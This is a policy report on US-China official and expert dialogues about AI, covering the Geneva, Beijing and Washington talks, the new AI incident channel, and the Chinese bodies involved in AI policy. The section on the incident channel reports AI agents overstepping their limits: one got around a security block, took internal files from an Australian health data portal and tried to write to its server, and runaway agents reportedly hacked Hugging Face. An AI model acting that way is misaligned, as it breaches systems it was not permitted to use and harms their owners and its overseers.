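# How the United States Can Engage Chinese AI Policy Bodies Through Official and Expert Dialogues

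## Official and expert dialogues, and the government talks held so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their governments have discussed its risks on and off since 2023. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed government talks on AI in November 2023. The two governments held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and no others for more than two years. President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks in Beijing in May 2026. In September 2026 they announced a standing dialogue and an AI incident channel, through which each government can warn the other of serious AI incidents. Scientists, former officials and think-tank scholars from the two countries have meanwhile kept up unofficial dialogues.

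An American administration can use these dialogues to tell the people who shape AI policy in China where it thinks the technology is heading, a more modest goal than a treaty. How well that works depends a good deal on who attends from the Chinese side and whether they can relay what they hear to decision-makers.

### Who attends, and what they can promise

Diplomats sort dialogues into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between serving government representatives. What they say counts as their government's position, and within their instructions they can commit it to steps such as a further meeting, a hotline, or a sentence in a public text. Speaking for a government also limits their flexibility. A delegate instructed to protest against export controls will read out the protest, and one with no instructions on a new subject can only promise to report home.

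Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments. They are therefore free to speculate, admit doubt, and try out ideas that neither government has approved. The talks usually produce a paper. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), a non-profit in New York, runs a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. In the dialogue's consensus text, which neither government has to act on, NCUSCR (2026) reviewed both countries' technology policies, from the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel to the "AI Plus" guidance that China's State Council issued in August 2025.

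Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and serving officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. The officials can listen, take notes and suggest ideas without making them policy, but they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Their private capacity is partly a formality, because everyone present assumes they will write a memo afterwards, and that is much of the reason for inviting them.

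The distinction between official and unofficial dialogues fits the American side better than the Chinese side. Many Chinese experts at unofficial (Track 2) meetings work for state universities or for institutes that answer to a ministry, so they often have slightly closer ties to their government than the American participants do.

### The party-state, and what there is to convey

In China's party-state, Communist Party bodies direct the ministries. The central commissions are senior Party bodies below the top leadership. Each sets policy for a field, and many have a ministry or agency as their office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services, is the office of one such commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is the office of another. Officials can also hold both Party and government posts. Wang Yi is foreign minister, but a seat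 on the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people, gives Wang more influence than the ministry does. A US official can find a Chinese ministry with a matching name, but that ministry may take its direction from a Party body.

Conveying a view of the AI trajectory (the expected course of AI capabilities and their effects over the coming months and years) has different requirements from negotiating limits. To negotiate a limit, both delegations need authority to trade commitments, and each government needs a way to check that the other complies. To convey a view, an official needs a forecast, reasons for it, and a listener who understands it and can pass it on. Suppose a US official tells a Chinese official that American laboratories expect AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to run most of their research within a year, and shares the test results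 behind that expectation. Neither side has conceded anything, and the exchange has succeeded if Chinese planners take the forecast into account. It could fail because the forecast never reaches those planners or because the people who hear it think it is a ruse to slow China down.

### Geneva and Lima

The record of government talks starts in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and recognised that AI's risks and opportunities called for formal bilateral talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The delegations met six months later.

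US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US side. Yang Tao of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), whose department handles North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the same posts. They point to a difficulty in the talks, because Washington sent technology specialists while Beijing sent the office that manages relations with Washington.

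According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's technical agencies, MOST and the CAC, did take part in a supporting role, together with the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, NDRC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In Geopolitechs' reading, Beijing saw the dialogue mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the American side treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, the two governments could have been satisfied or dissatisfied with the same meeting for unrelated reasons.

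The two governments published very different readouts, or summaries, of the meeting. The White House described a candid and constructive exchange on AI safety and risk management, and said the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The MFA emphasized global governance, with the United Nations as the main channel, and said its delegation had taken a stern position on US restrictions against China in AI. Neither government announced a joint text or a date for a second round.

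Ryan Hass, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution and a former China director at the NSC, later called the meeting "shambolic". The make-up of the delegations probably explains much of that. The American delegates had come to discuss the dangers of advanced models, but the Chinese delegation was led by a department that handled the bilateral relationship and whose grievance was about chips. This was a poor setting for conveying a forecast, because the Chinese specialists who could have judged it were there in support, and the person leading them had other instructions. Sandia gave a milder assessment, describing what the talks had produced by April 2025 as "modest".

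The firmest result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese wording, repeated in CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), matches this and adds that the two countries should develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. The White House published a corresponding line. Before the new dialogue opened, Asia Society called the nuclear sentence the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

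The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the sensors, intelligence summaries and decision aids that the person making that decision would rely on. A September 2026 CNN report, as retold by CCTV, shows why this gap matters, though the incident did not involve nuclear weapons. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Although a human was in control throughout, a US patrol was preparing to board the ship when an officer took a second look and found the mistake. Still, both governments published the Lima sentence in matching terms, which they did not do for some later announcements.

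Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's envoy post continued after Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Biden administration had staffed the channel, a problem that may be easier to fix than a quarrel. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while the technology moved so fast and incidents with frontier systems multiplied.

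### Beijing, New York, Washington

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a return visit by Xi in the autumn. The news about AI came from China two days later, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a daily briefing on 19 May that the two heads of state had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Guo gave no date, agenda or lead agency, and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it.

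Chinese scholars soon suggested agenda items. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the views of a Tsinghua scholar who thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and asked for narrower work: exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents, the topic the governments took up first.

They did so through the trade negotiators. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that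 Greer said the talks had left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls, which had soured the Geneva talks and which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, were therefore excluded, at least formally.

Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the first and second AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Beijing's first accounts gave less detail. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the economic and trade side of the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, and Stanciuc found nothing in Xinhua's readout about the American proposal. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the New York talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global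 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. By that count, the Geneva talks belong to a different series that the MFA had run.

Bessent gave a fuller version on CNBC. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes Bessent as saying that He Lifeng had agreed to a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Bessent hoped to start on protocols to give the two sides a common understanding of the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. This is about as close as the public record comes to a US official trying to convey a view of where AI is going. It also shows how conveying a view can turn into negotiating, since a protocol starts to oblige the two sides in a way that a common understanding does not.

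Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. China's readout of the leaders' talks, as Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, relayed it, had Xi telling Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology. The formal announcements followed at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the State Council, China's cabinet, side by side:

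| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

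The American and Chinese versions match almost clause for clause, which suggests that negotiators settled one text and each government then inserted its own term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". There is no sign of this in China's official English-language texts. Xinhua's 26 September bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

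The difference in names makes it harder to discuss where AI is heading, though it is trivial for most diplomatic purposes. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, and on 29 September he signed an order that, by CCTV's account, requires the US government to replace the old name with the new one. A Chinese official who hears an American counterpart warn about super intelligence therefore has to work out whether the warning is about future machines that surpass human ability or about today's software. An interpreter could easily choose the wrong meaning.

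The Washington summit also limited the purpose of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to talking but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). China's MFA had said in May that the two powers should work together to improve AI governance. These positions can coexist in a channel for exchanging views but would conflict fairly soon in one meant to write rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It also reported that the summit had brought no major breakthrough, though analysts saw value in its working groups.

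### Shenzhen and the round due in November

In a speech to NCUSCR in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington expected the leaders to meet in Shenzhen on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and advance the new dialogue, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. According to a copy of the article, ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. The stated purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

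Testing before release would go much further than incident alerts. Governments get evidence for their beliefs about the AI trajectory from model evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. If the two sides compared methods, each would learn what worries the other, even if they shared no results. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same dinner. According to the summary in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and exchanges between the two peoples. The summary does not mention him discussing testing or alerts.

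Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of 19 November. In the readout from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. This comes at the end of a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telecoms fraud. Trump proposes more cooperation in farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". Xi also says that communication between the two teams needs to keep up with communication between the leaders. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but the readout mentions no AI item in the plan.

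Senior Party figures Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming attended. Xinhua's list ends with "and others", so it is unclear whether anyone from a technology agency was present.

After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", a claim missing from the Chinese account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, contains this quotation and a second formula from the same interview, in which the rule covers only major military operations. The second formula is much narrower, a difference that matters legally and militarily, and it is unclear which one the presidents had in mind. Bessent may have based his claim only on Xi's general phrase about human control, or the leaders may have said more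 than Xinhua printed. Unlike the Lima sentence, the claim so far rests only on spoken remarks from one government.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they also differed over rules. Competition continued around the meeting. Three days before it, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but argued that none of this affected the agreement on military AI.

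It is unclear whether the dialogue round that both governments had promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters story mentions a separate session, a delegation or a result. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for that month, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said in September that they would meet, or they may have met in the last days of the month or let the date slip. No reliable source confirms any of these possibilities. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

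### The AI incident channel

The channel's purpose is clearer than its makeup. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call from Washington would help clear that up. AI agents had caused similar incidents in the months before the agreement. In June, according to CCTV, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got around a security block, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September. On CNBC, Bessent cited another case, in which runaway OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, and he blamed the company's management.

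Before the call can happen, somebody has to decide that the event qualifies. The only threshold on record is national security significance, which comes from Bessent's proposal, and Stan pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". A strict reading excludes the Australian case, because the victim was a third country, a company's software caused the harm, and nobody in China was harmed. Yet a Chinese official who wanted to understand how agents behave when they are obstructed would learn more from that case than from most briefings.

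Staffing is just as unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government can also pass on only what its own laboratories have told it, and neither side has published a description of how a company's report would reach the person staffing the channel.

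Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, is the only source for the claim that the channel already works. In the CCTV programme of 5 October, he welcomed the agreement and said that, as far as he knew, the channel had begun to operate. His account is second-hand and doesn't fit well with later American statements. Five weeks afterwards, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish a channel, and according to Phoenix TV's summary of the speech, the United States hoped to build one with China. Both could be right if a phone number exists without procedures for using it. The evidence better supports the reading that the two governments had agreed on the channel by mid-November but had not shown publicly that it was running.

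None of these accounts reports an alert by either side, but that is weak evidence about whether anyone has sent one. A government that received a warning about a dangerous model would have good reasons to keep it secret, and the government that sent it would have more. Abiri argued in Caixin that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An alert also covers only what a model has already done, so a US official who wants to discuss what models will do next year needs the dialogue.

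## Which Chinese bodies decide, regulate, advise on and test AI

No single body in Beijing is in charge of AI policy. Any counterpart a US delegation meets is part of a system in which a handful of Party leaders make the major decisions, about ten ministries and agencies regulate, plan or police, and a group of institutes does much of the testing. A forecast of what AI systems will do next year is relevant to nearly all of them, but few could both judge it and act on it.

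After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Asia Society and Matt Sheehan each published a map of the system. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, cautions in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that outsiders find it very hard to understand the turf wars involved and that parts of the piece are informed speculation. The maps agree on most points, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Sheehan recommends Asia Society's profiles of Chinese leaders, and Asia Society relies on Carnegie's research for the technical bodies.

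### The leaders and the commissions they run

Xi has not let any one subordinate control AI policy. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and thinks it has become more fragmented since the 2022 Party congress, as Xi divided AI among senior leaders whose agencies overlap and check one another. The central commissions and the State Council give direction and approval, and the State Council issued the two big development plans, in 2017 and 2025. Ministries and agencies write almost all the regulations.

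Cai Qi handles control and security. He ranks fifth on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and directs the Party's General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. He also chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as Xi once did, and has a position in the Central National Security Commission. The main AI regulator works under Cai, so Asia Society expects AI threat assessments to reach the top quickly through him. Foreigners can hardly use him to reach the top themselves. Asia Society thinks some of the people who matter most for AI may rarely meet American officials. Cai seems to be one of them, since he attended the Shenzhen meeting in November but runs no negotiation with Washington.

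Ding Xuexiang, who ranks one place below Cai, is responsible for development policy, which covers economic planning, public finance and innovation. As chair of the Central Science and Technology Commission, he helps coordinate state-backed programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure. The commission also identifies local policy experiments and spreads the ones it favours through MOST and provincial Party committees. If an American official predicted that AI would soon speed up its own development, Ding's staff would probably ask what to fund, while Cai's would ask about the risks.

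Vice Premier He Lifeng has the most experience dealing with Americans, as Bessent's regular counterpart in economic talks. He sits on the Politburo, though not on its Standing Committee, and runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs with Premier Li Qiang as deputy. He was deputy head and then head of the NDRC between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now, though the NDRC is formally part of Ding's portfolio. Sheehan says he does not know how these overlapping ties combine, but is inclined to think that a counterpart with several connections to the leadership is useful.

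Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, oversees industry and state-owned assets. Through MIIT and the agency that supervises state firms, Zhang influences computing infrastructure, hardware standards and the rules on procuring foreign AI chips for state systems.

Zhang probably also represented China at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, though the two maps conflict on this. Asia Society says that a vice minister from MOST represented China. Sheehan says that Beijing sent someone of Zhang's rank because the French invited Chinese leaders early and at leader level, whereas those leaders believed that their invitation to the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had come at the last minute. Both could be right if a vice minister travelled in Zhang's delegation. Zhang most likely led it, since Sheehan's account is more detailed and fits the Paris summit's shift of emphasis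 from safety towards industry.

All four leaders appear to have kept their posts through the autumn. Caixin's list of personnel changes from the Party's Central Committee meeting of 26 to 29 October names none of them. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reports that Cai also became president of the National Academy of Governance, a school for officials, in June. But the October meeting confirmed the Party's expulsion of 33 lower-ranking members, 24 of them full members of the Central Committee.

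### The regulator

The CAC has written and enforced most of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Its power over developers comes from requiring companies to file generative AI services with it before release. Developers of large language models must also complete a security assessment, and technical standards specify the tests. Asia Society describes the filing system as the main clearance such services need.

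The United States has no close equivalent to the CAC's system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, relies on voluntary arrangements with the laboratories and cannot block a release. The CAC has stronger powers over models, but it built its system to find politically unacceptable output, which it calls a matter of "content security", and has spent most of its time on that. CAISI's testers have looked mainly for dangerous capabilities.

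That is changing, at least marginally. Sheehan reports that over about two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have begun to target psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents. Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. He wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that regulation was extending from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents, and that regulators now had to manage behaviour as well as content (Zhuang, 2026, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*).

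Zhuang's essay, though, is about the health of the online environment, and it repeats Xi's warning that a Party which cannot master the internet cannot hold power for long. Americans briefing the regulator on agents that break out of test environments would find it already interested in agents, which it discusses alongside online rumours, fraud and virtual companions.

The CAC has a short line to the top leadership through Cai. Its experience with foreigners is uneven. In the early 2010s it dealt extensively with American technology companies that still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen every year. But Sheehan knows of little contact with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. Zhang Yongjun replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the CAC in September 2026, according to Xinhua's personnel notice of 20 September.

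### The planners, the scientists and the industry ministry

The NDRC has broad and mostly unwritten authority over AI. It is a "super ministry" that steers the economy and a good deal of money, and before 2023 its role in AI was building computing infrastructure. The release of ChatGPT showed that China was alarmingly far behind the United States. The leadership, which had been cracking down on technology companies, then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

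Beijing never announced this role, so the evidence for it is indirect. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations. It also leads the AI Plus plan, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's deputy heads runs an AI working group with members from across the government, but could not confirm it. Asia Society describes a reported leading group on semiconductors, with an office at the NDRC that includes an AI unit under Huang Ru, a microelectronics scientist and NDRC deputy head. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement.

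The NDRC's main expertise is in investment. According to Asia Society, it is not primarily a technical agency, and its AI work concentrates on data centres and industrial policy, with little on the safety of frontier models. It recently gained a say over AI firms that try to restructure overseas. It also houses the National Data Administration, founded in 2023 to create a national data market, which has met resistance from companies that don't want to give up their data. The NDRC can draw on He Lifeng and its seat in Geneva for experience with Americans. Its deputy heads changed twice in June 2026. Liu Sushe left for the culture ministry, as Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported, and Yue Xiuhu arrived three weeks later.

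The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) comes closest among China's ministries to being responsible for thinking about AI's long-term course. It was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan, and it was definitely the main body that carried it out. Its expert committees then published ethics and governance principles, some of which still appear in China's diplomatic texts. In 2023 the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST its office, with the minister, Yin Hejun, as office director. MOST gave up peripheral work such as agricultural research and concentrated on strategy, planning and China's dependence on foreign technology. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry should now serve as "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House science office that Kratsios directs. The parallel is loose because MOST also funds research.

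This advisory role makes MOST important for conveying a view of where AI is heading, and Sheehan recommends it for that purpose. It is less useful on regulation, where its influence has been shrinking. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields, including AI, but MIIT was in charge of the final rule when it appeared in 2025. MOST has some international experience. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister and former AI scientist, represented China at the British summit in 2023, and MOST officials were part of the delegation in Geneva. MOST has also changed a vice minister since the spring. Chen Jiachang has left and, according to Xinhua's notice of 26 June, Zhang Guangjun has arrived.

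MIIT covers AI in industry, broadly defined. Its political superior is Zhang Guoqing, and Yu Xiaohui became a vice minister in September. The ministry co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them through subordinate institutes, which set industry standards and test and certify products. MIIT can probably say more than any other ministry about how fast Chinese companies are adopting AI, which is a major part of any forecast of the technology's effects.

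### Diplomats, trade officials and the security services

The MFA speaks for China on AI abroad. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson responded courteously to the American term "super intelligence" but left the question open. The spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the wording, and that the parties could discuss the matter and look for consensus since the technology was still developing.

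The Department of Arms Control now coordinates AI policy within the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), and its chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan would consider a delegation led by this department an improvement on the one the North American department led in Geneva. The MFA also promotes China's multilateral projects, including the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. It can therefore talk fluently about principles, sovereignty and the United Nations. But it lacks the technical staff to assess a specific model, and it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. It relies heavily on the expertise of outside scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University.

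The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body, sits above the foreign ministry. It was on China's list of participants in Geneva, which was unusual because Beijing has traditionally left diplomacy to state organisations. Sheehan would like more commissions to take part.

Two economic ministries are involved through the trade talks. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, which gives it more leverage over technology than the MFA has, but the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security. Li Chenggang, who took part in the New York talks of 20 September, received the title of international trade representative that day. The Ministry of Finance has little to do with AI policy, but Sheehan thinks it could keep a coordinating role because one of its vice ministers, Liao Min, reportedly worked with Bessent before the May summit to set up the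 dialogue.

The Ministry of Public Security polices networks. Its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau runs a graded system of security obligations for companies and is paying growing attention to weaknesses in AI systems and the risks of deploying them. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities. If any part of the Chinese government knows in detail how well AI models can hack, it is probably this ministry. It is also among the hardest bodies for an American delegation to approach, and it could use anything it learned from Americans in its own operations.

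The armed forces have a separate structure under the Central Military Commission. Since 2018 the commission's science and technology arm has run rapid-response groups in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. These groups watch for commercial breakthroughs, connect them to military users and can pass their assessments upwards, bypassing the civilian ministries. Asia Society found signs that the groups have kept working through the purges of recent years.

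The October plenum confirmed the expulsion of the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the Central Military Commission, to the Politburo, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported. Zhang Shengmin is also a deputy secretary of the Party's discipline commission, according to Caixin. If Trump and Xi did agree in November on human involvement in military decisions, the Pentagon has very few senior Chinese officers with whom to work out what that means.

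### The bodies that write standards, test models and advise

Much of the Chinese state's knowledge of how advanced models behave is held by organisations that have no power to stop such a model. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds it in Washington too.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is the closest of these organisations to having real authority. It works under the CAC, and its standards can determine what a model has to pass. Its recently formed working group on AI safety and security, WG9, leads many of the new standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become a key place where the party-state works out what frontier AI risks are and how to handle them. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is also part of the CAC's system and coordinates responses to cyber incidents. Its staff would probably have relevant facts if an AI agent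 attacked Chinese networks, but neither government has said that CNCERT has any part in the AI incident channel.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does similar work for MIIT and is one of the government's main sources of technical advice. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes problems that evaluators at CAISI would recognise: AI safety is becoming harder to test than conventional network or data security, defences are still at an exploratory stage, and traditional management methods do not fit.

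Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, builds AI models and studies their dangers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation with close ties to foreign researchers, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory's counterpart in the capital is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Including the academy in an official meeting would be awkward because it has been on the Entity List, the US register of organisations subject to export restrictions, since 2025.

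The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025, is closely associated with its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and speaks about extreme risks more bluntly than most. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. This shows that a Chinese scientist with official standing can say such things in public, but not whether anyone above him agrees. Asia Society will treat Zeng's inclusion in or absence from the Chinese delegation as a clue to how Beijing approaches the talks.

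Tsinghua University has several institutes with political connections. Xue Lan, dean of its Institute for AI International Governance, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the institute's honorary dean. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian works, hosts dialogues with Americans. Other advisers work at Fudan University in Shanghai and in government think tanks. In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the oldest of these think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises this essay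 and others, and adds that such views help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, connects many of these institutions. It was China's first attempt at a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, and it debuted at the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and CCID, a think tank affiliated with MIIT. Xue Lan and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao are among its senior backers.

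The association resembles CAISI less than its name suggests. It is a network and does not test models itself, though several members do. It is not formally part of the government, although people told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC. He cannot tell whether it has any power beyond what its members already had. Asia Society thinks the association has good relations with leading Chinese laboratories but sees no sign that it works with developers as closely as CAISI's evaluators do. Americans therefore have to approach particular members to compare testing methods, and a different body to get a government commitment.

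### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The best guide to what these specialists jointly believe is version 2.0 of a document, which TC260 and CNCERT released on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. It covers nearly thirty risks and pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a broad coalition worked on it under the CAC's guidance, with contributors from leading laboratories, universities, government-linked technical bodies and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

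The drafters sort the risks into three categories. Some are inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, and some arise when people apply it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version adds a third category for wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs and energy demand. The second version also introduces a way to grade risk. An assessor looks at how intelligent the system is, what it does and how widely people use it, then assigns the risk one of five levels from low to "extremely serious". The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt this scale to their field.

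The drafters worry that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They warn that extremists and terrorists might obtain it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. They propose keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data, which would help with what a model has memorised but do little about documents it retrieves later. They also recognise that criminals could use open models, which anyone can download and modify, to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to everything built on it. Their only countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which leaves a similar gap. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying but still see the acknowledgement as a real step, because Beijing has generally encouraged open models and had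 never before discussed their risks so authoritatively.

A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to provide "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch suits a system that runs in its owner's data centre, but it is much less useful against an open model that thousands of people have copied or an agent that has already moved to someone else's server.

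Chinese commentators took the passage seriously. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "major leap" from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website.

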